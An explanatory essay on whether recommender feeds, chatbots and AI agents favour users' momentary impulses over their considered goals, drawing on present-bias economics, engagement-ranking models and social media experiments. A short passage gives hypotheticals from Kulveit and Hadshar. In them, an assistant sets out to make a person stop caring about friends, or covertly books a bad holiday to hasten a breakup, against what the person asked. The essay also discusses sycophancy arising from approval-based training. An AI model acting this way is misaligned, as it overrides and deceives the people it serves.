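# Does AI serve people's impulses at the expense of their long-term goals?

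## What people want now and what they want on reflection

A person who decided at breakfast to be asleep by eleven is still watching short videos at midnight, and as each one ends the next one starts. Two of this person's wants conflict. The *momentary want* is what someone is drawn to at the instant of choosing, here another video. The *considered goal* is what the same person would choose in advance or on reflection, here a night's sleep. People had such conflicts over food, drink, money and work long before computers existed, but now an artificial intelligence (AI) system is often involved at the moment of choice. Software picks the next video, a chatbot writes the reply, or a shopping tool places the order. The question is whether the AI system strengthens the momentary want or the considered goal when the two conflict.

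A common worry is that AI strengthens people's momentary wants. Many AI systems learn from what people do, and people often do things they wish they hadn't. Many also belong to companies that earn more the longer people use them. But the same systems help people find music, friends and information they are glad to have, and a system could in principle learn from people's plans as well as their clicks. Judging the worry requires a little of the economics of self-control and a rough idea of how the systems work.

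### Present bias

Economists usually explain the midnight viewer by *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to the present and so abandon an earlier plan when the time comes to act on it. Someone who is merely impatient cares less about each later day, but always by the same proportion, so their preference between two future dates stays the same as the dates approach. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate the difference with a chore. In February, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most people would put the work off and accept the extra hour.

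The video works the same way, except that the pleasant part comes first. Suppose the viewer values watching it at 6 and the next day's tiredness at −10, and counts anything in the future at half its value. In the morning, both the video and the tiredness are in the future, so the total is (6 − 10) / 2 = −2 and the viewer plans not to watch. At midnight, only the tiredness is still in the future, so the same values give 6 − 5 = +1 and the viewer watches.

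In O'Donoghue and Rabin's general form, leaving out ordinary long-run discounting, β (beta) is the weight a person gives to everything later than now. An act with an immediate reward *v* and a later cost *c* is worth *v* − β*c* at the moment of choosing, and β(*v* − *c*) to someone planning it ahead. Whenever *v* lies between β*c* and *c*, the person will do something they had planned not to do. For the tired viewer, that means watching any video worth between 5 and 10. Below 5, the viewer goes to sleep, and above 10, the video is worth the lost sleep by either calculation. Better selection of videos can therefore help or hurt the viewer. It may replace a video worth 4 with one worth 6, which keeps the viewer up against the morning's plan, or one worth 8 with one worth 11, which the viewer would have approved in advance.

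A weight of one half makes the arithmetic easy but exaggerates the bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* pools estimates of this weight, β, and finds an average of 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. At 0.75, the videos a viewer would watch now but on reflection would rather skip are only those worth between 7.5 and 10, and the viewer in the example would have gone to bed.

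A *self-control problem* is a recurring gap between what a person plans to do and what the person then does. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who foresee their self-control problems sophisticated and those who don't naive, and they suspect that most people are partly both. People who foresee the problem have a reason to use a *commitment device*, a limit they place on their own later choices, such as a daily cap on an app. Another example, which O'Donoghue and Rabin mention, is the Christmas club, a savings scheme that holds money back until December. A commitment device can also leave the unwanted option available but make it harder or more expensive to choose, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare points out.

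Naive people, who don't expect to give in to temptation, see no need to restrict themselves, so if few users switch on an app's time limit, that doesn't show that the rest are content with their hours. Foresight doesn't always help either. Someone who is sure of giving in at half past midnight has less reason to hold out at midnight, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when rewards are immediate, the same reasoning can apply at each earlier moment, so that the person gives in much too early.

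When a person wants one thing at midnight and another at breakfast, it is hard to say which preference should count, because both are the person's own. O'Donoghue and Rabin grant that comparing the welfare of someone whose preferences change over time is problematic in principle. They mostly look for outcomes that the person would prefer at every point in time. Where there are none, they think the natural standard is how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future. That is a reasonable default, but people sometimes make resolutions that are too strict, and staying up late to watch a film can be worth it.

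### Reading wants from behaviour

Software cannot observe the goals people hold on reflection. It mostly has a record of what they did. Economists call a preference a *revealed preference* when they infer it from what a person does, and a *stated preference* when the person reports it when asked.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to explain the problem with inferring what people want from what they consume. A party guest empties the bowl almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest finishes those too and goes home wishing to have eaten fewer. The host meant well but made things worse. If the bowl had held salad, the same inference would probably have done no harm. Online, Kleinberg and colleagues note, the most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be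 the best one, while clickbait can draw many views and have little value to anyone who opened it.

Behaviour can reveal considered goals as well as impulses, as when someone sets a cap on an app at breakfast. Stated preferences have faults too, since people answer surveys carelessly or describe the person they would like to be. *Compass* (2026), a paper on a tool that prompts people to reflect while they scroll, describes "reflective preferences" as those that emerge when users think about their goals, their values and how they use their time. It adds that these preferences can change, so a setting chosen once in an app's menu may no longer fit a year later.

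### How a recommender system works

A *recommender system* is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and chooses or ranks items accordingly. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Instagram, TikTok and X, and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon.

According to Meta's public description, *Instagram Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the software gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 700. Other models then predict whether the person will like a post, comment on it, skip it or send it to a friend, and how long they will look at it. For the top post only, the system also predicts how likely it is to keep the person spending time in the feed during that session. The system scores about 500 posts and puts the highest-scoring ones first.

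The software uses weights to combine many predictions into one score. In May 2026, X published code for its "For You" feed, with a description of how it calculates the score. A neural network estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click and "dwell" (time spent on the post). The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts posts by the total. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that people are likely to report ranks lower.

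If a like had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, a post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34 and rank higher, although it would get fewer likes. Companies choose the weights and change them. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, reports that Facebook once counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020.

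Finally, the system records what the user does with the ranked posts, and the models use that record to make their next predictions. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves data on more than half a million videos. X says it has dropped every hand-written rule about which features of a post matter and relies on a neural network to determine relevance from each user's history.

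Nearly all the quantities in these sums are forms of *engagement*, or measured use: clicks, likes, replies, viewing time, session length. Engagement is a practical choice because companies can measure it for every post within seconds. A company may also care whether people are still glad of the app next year, but as Narayanan explains, nobody has a good way to trace that outcome back to the choice of one post. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on recommending for the long term, says it is common in the industry to predict how likely each item is to get a brief engagement and show the one with the highest chance.

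It is hard to run a feed without some form of ranking. Instagram has said that by 2016, before it ranked posts, users were missing 70 per cent of their feeds. Narayanan therefore defends recommendation itself but criticises optimising it for engagement.

### How feedback training works

A chatbot writes its answers instead of picking them from a pool, so people's preferences influence it in a different way. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Without further training, the model makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one such model completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with loosely related scraps of web text.

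*Feedback training* adjusts a language model towards the answers that raters or users prefer. In Lambert's outline, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's judgements about which answers are better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scores well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step in much the same way, but with several reward signals at once. These include whether users like an answer and whether it is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for the model.

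Approval is thus only one part of feedback training, which is just one of the things developers now do to a model after its initial training. For tasks such as mathematics, they can also reward answers that a program has confirmed are correct. Lambert still calls the reward in feedback training a proxy at best, meaning a stand-in for what developers want.

A rating is more deliberate than a swipe, because the rater has at least read the answer. But it usually comes before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day, and compares a blunt reply with a warm one. A rater can tell immediately which is nicer to read, but the user won't know until the next day which leads to the better presentation. Present bias leads people to give too little weight to that later result.

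### Three routes to the impulse

An AI system might favour what people want in the moment because it learns from impulsive behaviour. This can happen even if no one intends it and the company doesn't profit from it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals collected in bulk over-represent fast, emotional responses, so the software learns more about what people react to than about what they would endorse. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who trained on completed views instead of thumbs-up votes because they had far more data on completed views. He imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that she later regrets watching. The software records how long she watched, but it has no record of her regret unless someone asks her.

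It might also do so because *its owner profits from use*. A paper on feeds from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes how social media companies sell their users' attention to advertisers and so tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits. YouTube and TikTok mostly charge advertisers per view, which rewards long viewing, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action such as a click.

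A company that leaves its users feeling worse may lose them, but the loss is slow and hard to trace. The company can test a change for a week and see viewing time go up. If people drift away six months later, it will have made many other changes by then and can seldom tell which one drove them off. For a chatbot sold by monthly subscription, income depends less directly on time spent, although people do stop paying for things they no longer use.

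The remaining route is that AI *removes the delay between wanting and acting*. Autoplay does this for video, and an *AI agent*, a system that carries out actions such as a purchase instead of only giving answers, could do it for almost anything. Narayanan writes that platforms deliberately rely on automatic decisions, which they call "frictionless design", and treat a user's resistance to impulse as a problem to be solved. The arithmetic of present bias shows why a pause matters. If our viewer had to order the video well ahead, both the pleasure and the tiredness would lie in the future at the time of ordering, and the sum would be −2 instead of the +1 it is without the wait.

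Friction also obstructs goals that people hold on reflection. Suppose some paperwork involves 6 units of tedium now and brings 10 units of benefit later, and a person gives future effects half the weight of immediate ones. A week ahead, both the tedium and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth half of (10 − 6), or +2, and the person plans to do it. When the time comes, only the benefit is discounted, so the task is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and the person puts it off. An AI agent that fills in the forms removes the immediate tedium, and with it the reason for delay. Whether speed favours impulses or considered goals therefore depends on whether the pleasant or the unpleasant part comes first.

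The nine cases that follow test these routes, alone and in combination. Each route needs a different remedy. Better signals would help a well-meaning company whose software is wrong about what its users want, but a company whose revenue depends on time spent has little reason to adopt them. Neither better signals nor a different source of revenue would restore a pause that the design has removed. The evidence is strongest for social media feeds, more recent for chatbots, and thinnest for AI agents.

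## A model in which more engagement leaves users worse off

A company that earns nothing from its feed and only wants its users to be happy can still make them worse off if it takes what they do as evidence of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues, who compare online feeds to a bowl of potato chips, built a mathematical model of such a company. They deliberately left out profit to see how much harm this misreading could do without it. Anyone who relies only on behaviour faces the same problem, including a volunteer who writes a browser plug-in to reorder people's feeds for their own good.

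### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user has two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and holds the considered goals, while the impulsive self reacts to the item in front of it. (Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 2 and system 1.) The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
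- *W*, the outside option, is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.
- *q*, the span, is the chance that the reflective self still wants more after an item.
- *p*, the *moreishness*, is the chance that an item makes the user take the next one without deciding to.

A session begins with items the user wants. The first is certain, and after each one, another follows with probability *q*, so the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average. Each is worth *v* to the reflective self but takes up time worth *W*, so their expected net value is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*).

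At some point the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only if the last item did not set off the impulsive self. With probability *p* the user takes another item, with probability *p*² one more after that, and so on, which makes *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average. They are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each takes up time worth *W*. Adding the wanted and unwanted items together gives:

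expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here means what the reflective self gains from a session compared with doing something else. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It cannot control the impulsive self, but it knows how sessions usually turn out, so the user stays away if the expected utility is negative.

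Suppose an item is worth 2, the outside option is worth 1 and the span is 0.9. With no moreishness, the user looks at 10 items on average and gains 1 from each. If moreishness rises to 0.8, four unwanted items follow, so the session lengthens to 14 items and its value drops from 10 to 6. At 10/11, there are ten unwanted items, which cancel the gain from the wanted ones. If moreishness rises any further, the user quits.

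| Span *q* | Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The company in the last row improved its feed differently. It left moreishness at zero and found items that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, which raised the span to 0.95. Its users also look at 20 items per session, but they gain 20 from them. Both companies could have started from the feed in the top row, run a series of tests and watched session length double. Neither could tell from session length whether its users now gain twice as much as before, as this company's do, or nothing, as the other's do.

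### Chips and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues call the harmless kind of content salad and the kind that's hard to stop consuming chips. A restaurant knows what is in its food, but a platform has little or no data on what its users get out of a video. The platform also has far more items to choose from. A fairer comparison would be a host who could engineer each chip to make the guests eat as many as possible.

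Suppose a company can change only the moreishness of its feed. As long as users get positive utility, they keep coming, and a slightly more moreish feed makes their sessions slightly longer. Sessions are therefore longest at the point where users' utility reaches zero, which in the example is a moreishness of 10/11. This holds for any span and value of the items, provided that users had a reason to visit in the first place.

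The company would be puzzled to see engagement climb with each change and then, after one more small step, fall from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

Moreish items are often more enjoyable too, in which case some moreishness is good for the user. Suppose the average value of an item starts at 2 and rises by 0.04 with every 0.1 of moreishness. At a moreishness of 0.5, an item is worth 2.2, so the ten wanted items bring a net 12. One unwanted item subtracts 1, leaving 11, compared with the original 10. Session length and utility rise together up to this point. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, and at a moreishness of about 0.93 the user looks at almost 24 items and gains nothing. A company that checked early on whether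 longer sessions made its users happier would find that they did, and could go badly wrong by relying on that result later.

More engagement can leave users worse off even when no impulse is involved. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching because it takes them longer to learn what they came for. If the span rises from 0.9 to 0.95 but the value of each item drops from 2 to 1.4, the session doubles to 20 items and its utility falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever maximising session length leaves users worse off, the resulting feed is either more moreish than the best available feed for users or has a longer span and less valuable items.

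They also prove that maximising session length gives users nearly as much value as they could get, if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Ranking by engagement is therefore reasonable for some feeds, and the practical problem is to find out which.

A company can't tell from session length whether more engagement is leaving users worse off, but other evidence might help. It could ask people how long they meant to stay. In the example with a moreishness of 10/11, they want 10 items and take 20. It could also ask how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if moreishness is greater than the span, and eventually rises if the span is greater. The company could also count how many people turn up, because a more moreish feed drives some away while it lengthens the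 sessions of those who stay. Or it could insert a break. People who still want more will carry on afterwards, so if many leave at once, the content was probably keeping them there against their wishes.

Menus of suggestions pose a similar problem. Showing more thumbnails gives the reflective self better options, but each one may also tempt the impulsive self. If each of five thumbnails has an independent 20 per cent chance of tempting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a company that chooses the number of suggestions to maximise session length will tend to show more than is best for the user, although they also construct a case in which it shows fewer.

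### If users don't see it coming

The model is purely theoretical and uses assumptions that keep the algebra short. The assumption that protects users most is that the reflective self knows how often it will lose control, so no feed can push its expected utility below zero. Without that foresight, users can end up below zero. If moreishness is 0.95 but users expect it to be zero, they look forward to a gain of 10, sit through 19 unwanted items and end up at −9. They come back because they still expect a gain of 10, so the company sees sessions of 29 items and no one quitting.

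Real users are probably in between, since the experiment in *Digital Addiction* suggests that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a market that has both kinds of user and platforms that do pursue profit. A dominant platform and a rival each decide how much harmful content to show, where harmful content lowers well-being but increases time spent. Rational users consider the harm when they choose a platform, and naive users do not.

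In this model, users' ability to leave a platform limits harmful content only if enough of them can recognize it. If few users are rational, the dominant platform shows as much harmful content as it can, because the naive users stay anyway. The rational users go to the rival but are no better off, because their only alternative is so bad that the rival can add harmful content until they are barely willing to join. Strengthening the rival therefore helps nobody while awareness is low. With more rational users, both platforms show less harmful content, which benefits naive users too, though it can also leave the dominant platform with the whole market.

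Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that each item comes independently from a pool that does not adapt to the user. Real feeds do adapt, which gives users some power over them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue.

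Suppose the singer keeps this person listening for 20 minutes on average, and calm music for 10. Software that maximises listening time will recommend the calm music only if the listener turns the singer down more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that listeners who look far enough ahead can get the feed they want, while the rest get the one that best serves the software's objective. How far ahead they must look depends on the case, and can be a long way. A signal that takes even a little effort, such as an extra click to show dislike, considerably reduces how far ahead they must look. That matters because people who give too little weight to the future struggle to train a feed through repeated refusals.

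Finally, the model leaves out habit formation. Moreishness depends only on the content and the design, so yesterday's session has no effect on today's. If heavy use today makes it harder to stop tomorrow, each unwanted item does harm beyond the time it takes up, and a user who judges the app one session at a time will underestimate that harm. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who form habits under software that maximises engagement. Those who found most of the content addictive mostly ended up overusing it, and those who found little of it addictive gradually left.

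### Which self counts

So far, whether the user is worse off has been judged only by the reflective self's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues present this as a choice, treating those preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. In the 20-item session with a utility of zero, the user took ten items because something in the feed appealed to the impulsive self. If that pleasure were worth 1 per item and counted in full, it would make up for the lost time and raise the session's utility to 10, the same as the session with no moreishness.

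More data on behaviour would not be enough to show what users value. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) explain in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that behaviour depends both on what people value and on how well they pursue it. A guest who empties a bowl of chips may love chips or may be bad at stopping. To infer values from behaviour, a designer has to add what Gorman and Armstrong call normative assumptions, such as a rule that moral values matter more than tastes. A well-meaning company that ranks by engagement makes the normative assumption that people reliably do what is best for them by their own standards.

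Gorman and Armstrong also simulated software that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that may suit the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that may exploit the user's irrational tendencies, such as cliffhangers. The better these features match the user's preferences and tendencies, the more likely the user is to watch the video to the end.

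Software that knew everything about the user and aimed for completed views got about 77 per cent of its videos watched to the end. The user's average reward was −2.4, where zero is the reward for doing something else. Software that always picked the video closest to the user's preferences got 46 per cent of its videos watched to the end, but the reward was about +3. Software that started out knowing only the user's preferences did less harm at first, but more as it learned the user's weaknesses.

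The sign of the −2.4 result depends on how much Gorman and Armstrong assume the user's other activities are worth. They also assume that only a match with preferences counts as a reward, so the simulation is not evidence that cliffhangers harm real viewers. It does show that a system can serve users badly even when it has accurate information about what they value. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a well-meaning company goes wrong because it lacks that information. The software with the 77 per cent success rate had exact information about what its user valued and still picked worse videos, because its goal was completed views.

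Even a designer with the right goal has to decide which part of a person to serve. In *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on getting AI systems to do what people want, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) describe a person as a set of parts with different goals and a process that turns those goals into action, much as a vote turns many opinions into one decision. An AI system that simply followed the result of that process could work against the person's other goals. If someone asked an assistant for help to be more productive at work, for example, it might reason that they would get more done if they stopped caring about friends, family and sport, and try to bring that about.

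Serving the parts directly also has dangers. In another of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with a partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner debates, concludes that the person secretly wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to hasten the breakup. A system might instead learn everything about the person, including both the parts and the process, and then reason on their behalf with more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar reply that nobody knows which parts would prevail, and that values that are easy to compute might crowd out the others.

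Feeds face a milder form of the same choice. Ranking by engagement follows however the struggle between the selves turns out. Ranking by considered goals sides with the long-term self, which is not always what the person wants either. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an imaginary pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos but wouldn't want to live without them, and has settled on buying only a few small bags. When the pantry registers the empty bags, it orders bigger ones. This undoes a compromise the owner was content with, as ordering only vegetables would.

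### Can people trust their own reflection?

Considered goals can be mistaken, conformist, or just what people like to say about themselves. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, cite the finding that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows the software recommends. They take the list to show what people think they should watch, but a sceptic could say it shows what people would like to be seen watching, even if no one else sees the list.

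The goals people form on reflection are also easy to influence. The science magazine Nautilus describes an experiment in which researchers briefly prompted some Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction. Those users then reported feeling less in control, blamed themselves more and had a stronger wish to cut down. And Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that in familiar settings where people have had plenty of practice, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes by a wide margin.

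These are good reasons not to treat a survey answer as the truth about what a person wants. Morewedge and colleagues themselves advise against replacing behaviour with stated preferences, since people often know what they prefer without being able to explain why. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". But momentary wants are at least as easy to influence. If we doubt a person's wish to cut down because it followed a prompt about addiction, we should also doubt a wish for another video that followed autoplay and a well-chosen thumbnail.

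A designer also doesn't need a complete account of what someone really wants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that the pantry could keep ordering fruit and vegetables and treat only the Doritos as doubtful. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly uses a model that separates how tempting an item is from how much it benefits the user, but leaves open what the benefit consists of. The central result of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes even less. Two feeds can have the same session length and different value as long as people sometimes keep scrolling through things that do little for them by any standard they hold, which most people who have used a feed will find easy to believe.

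In a comment on the essay by Kulveit and Hadshar, Charlie Steiner argues that there are many acceptable ways to settle a person's inner conflicts, and that people need a process they can trust by their own standards. Kulveit answers that he worries instead about starting a process without understanding it and ending up somewhere bad. An engagement-ranked feed fits that description fairly well, since the people who run it do not know whether they are serving users' impulses or their long-term goals. A daily limit that users choose, and can change the next morning, is much easier to understand. It is also better evidence of what users want than a survey answer, because people have to live with the limit they set, and those who only want to sound virtuous have less reason to set one.

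## How much social media use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction*, a paper by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, probably gives the best measurement so far of the gap between the time people spend on social media and the time they would choose in advance. Between March and July 2020, the economists let about 1,200 American adults set their own daily limits and compared them with about 800 others who had none.

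Allcott and colleagues recruited people through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android program that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. The researchers call this social media use, although browsers account for 44 of the minutes. More than half of the participants said they used their phones too much, and on average those people wanted to cut down by 34 per cent. People can say this without acting on it, so the researchers used two randomised treatments to see what they would do.

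### Payments and limits

For three weeks, the first treatment offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, compared with people who were not offered the money.

That drop shows only that they valued those hours at less than $2.50 each. After the payments stopped, the people who had been earning the bonus still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the other group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Both groups had the same apps and the same incentives by then, so present circumstances can't explain the difference. Using the apps less had made people want them less. This is habit formation, which need not be harmful, since people also come to enjoy an instrument more as they practise it.

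Just before the paid weeks, participants predicted the lasting drop fairly accurately. By then they had known about the money for three weeks but had hardly cut back, even though starting early would have made the paid weeks easier.

The second treatment offered no payment but let participants set a daily limit for each app, with any change to a limit taking effect the next day. People who always stick to their plans have no use for such a commitment device, so using the limits reveals self-control problems. Responding to the payments does not, because payments would change anyone's behaviour.

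About 89 per cent of those offered limits set at least one strict enough to affect them, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks, long after the researchers had stopped walking them through the settings. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. When offered money to give up the limits for three weeks, they turned down an average of $4.20 to keep them. A small group, picked at random, received what they chose.

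Participants would have cut about 53 minutes from their earlier use if they had strictly obeyed the limits, but most could postpone a limit when they reached it, and often did. Participants saved 22 minutes but spent 12 of them on other apps. The paid group did not shift time to other apps, and the researchers could not explain why.

### From 22 minutes to 48

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues calculated this figure with a model that combines the results of both treatments, rather than observing it directly.

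In the model, each extra minute on the apps is worth a little less than the one before, and people stop when the next minute is no longer worth it. Temptation adds a fixed amount per hour to the value of the apps when people are choosing whether to use them, but not when they are planning ahead. The payments make it possible to express that amount in dollars. An offer of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or about 22 minutes per dollar. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have. If the limits removed all temptation, as the model assumes, temptation adds about $1.09 an hour to the value of the apps.

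Habit then enlarges the effect. According to the model, an extra minute a day during one three-week period directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after and so on, or about 0.49 in total. Someone who gives in to temptation every day therefore builds up a habit that adds 0.49 minutes for each minute of use. Those added minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is:

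24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes.

One result of the experiment conflicts with this last step. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that people's motivation may have waned, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to money. The experiment measured a reduction of 22 minutes, and the other 26 minutes depend on the model. On the other hand, people can postpone the limits, which probably leaves some temptation in place, and most of the 19 alternative calculations in the paper produce a larger effect.

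The effect of self-control problems also varies widely between people. In a policy brief from June 2026, also called *Digital Addiction*, the same economists estimate that these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They inferred the spread from how strict the limits were, so it may miss people who overuse the apps without realising it. Participants with neither limits nor payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had been using the apps and offered a small reward for an accurate guess.

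### What the extra time costs

Using social media less had little effect on people's well-being. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of 53 per cent of it. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. But both reduced the behaviours that made participants feel addicted, such as losing sleep over the phone or staying on it longer than they meant to.

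Giving up a platform completely has had similarly small effects. The 2026 brief cites an earlier experiment in which four weeks without Facebook also improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a more recent one in which five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05. An improvement of 0.09 is between a quarter and two-fifths of the typical effect of psychological programmes such as self-help or individual therapy. That is respectable for something free, but much less than some critics of social media would expect. A few weeks may be too short to show the full benefit, or the full harm of losing touch with people.

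The researchers also estimated how much the overuse costs people. The limits removed 24.3 minutes of use a day. Judged by people's own plans, the most valuable of those minutes were almost worth having, and the least valuable fell short by $1.09 an hour. The average shortfall is half that, which comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people were willing to give up to keep the limits. Across all 254 million American users, the loss would be about $20 billion a year.

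The benefits appear to be much larger. Economists measure them as *consumer surplus*, the most that people would pay for something minus what they actually pay. The brief cites estimates of $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in the United States for a single platform. Someone can therefore spend too long on Instagram and still be better off with it than without it. But these estimates assume that everyone else will stay on the platform, and that assumption matters a great deal.

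### Apps that their own users would remove

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Students first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. By the usual reasoning, users value both apps a good deal.

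Bursztyn and colleagues next asked students to suppose that the other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate. The amounts fell to $39 and $37, as one would expect if people value an app partly because their friends are on it. Finally, they asked about switching the app off for all participating students at once, including the person answering. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. Students who didn't use the apps would have paid even more.

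Someone can value an app and also wish it gone. Suppose a student's social life is worth 10 when nobody on campus uses Instagram. Once everybody else is on it, her social life is worth 4 if she stays off, because she misses plans and jokes, and 6 if she joins. She is right to join, but she would still rather have the 10 she started with. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They asked users who wished an app could be switched off for everyone why they stayed. The most common answer was the fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76 per cent of such Instagram users and 40 per cent of such TikTok users.

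The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram the order was reversed, at 46 and 57 per cent. Some of the difference may arise because the first measure concerned a month's break with fellow students and the second concerned abolishing the app for good. Only 5 per cent wanted a world without the Maps app, so few students resent their phones in general. College students are also unusually heavy users who live close together, and the pressure to join may be weaker among older people.

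The student in the example does not have a self-control problem. She could decide on Sunday to check Instagram every evening, do so, and have no regrets, because her friends are there. A daily limit would make her worse off, and software with perfect information about her considered goals would still open Instagram for her. Her situation would improve only if everyone changed their behavior.

However, the two problems can make each other worse. If one student stays on the app an extra hour out of habit, her friends find it a little harder to stay away. Allcott and colleagues note that their model leaves this out, so it may understate how much use would fall if everyone's self-control improved together.

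### A few seconds' wait

People who do overuse an app may not need to be locked out of it. The tired viewer in the earlier example would have turned down a video that had to be ordered well in advance, and a short delay might have the same effect if temptation fades quickly.

Phone Dashboard included a test of this idea. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes depending on their group, and others could not extend it at all. As of June 2026, the researchers had not published the results. The time limits built into Apple and Google phones mostly let people continue immediately, which may be one reason few people use them.

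There is more evidence on one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open an app they have chosen to use less. By default it shows a six-second breathing exercise, then asks whether they want to continue. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, by Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, followed 280 people for six weeks. According to TIME, the average user ended up opening the chosen apps 57 per cent less, partly because they turned back at the prompt and partly because they tried to open them less often.

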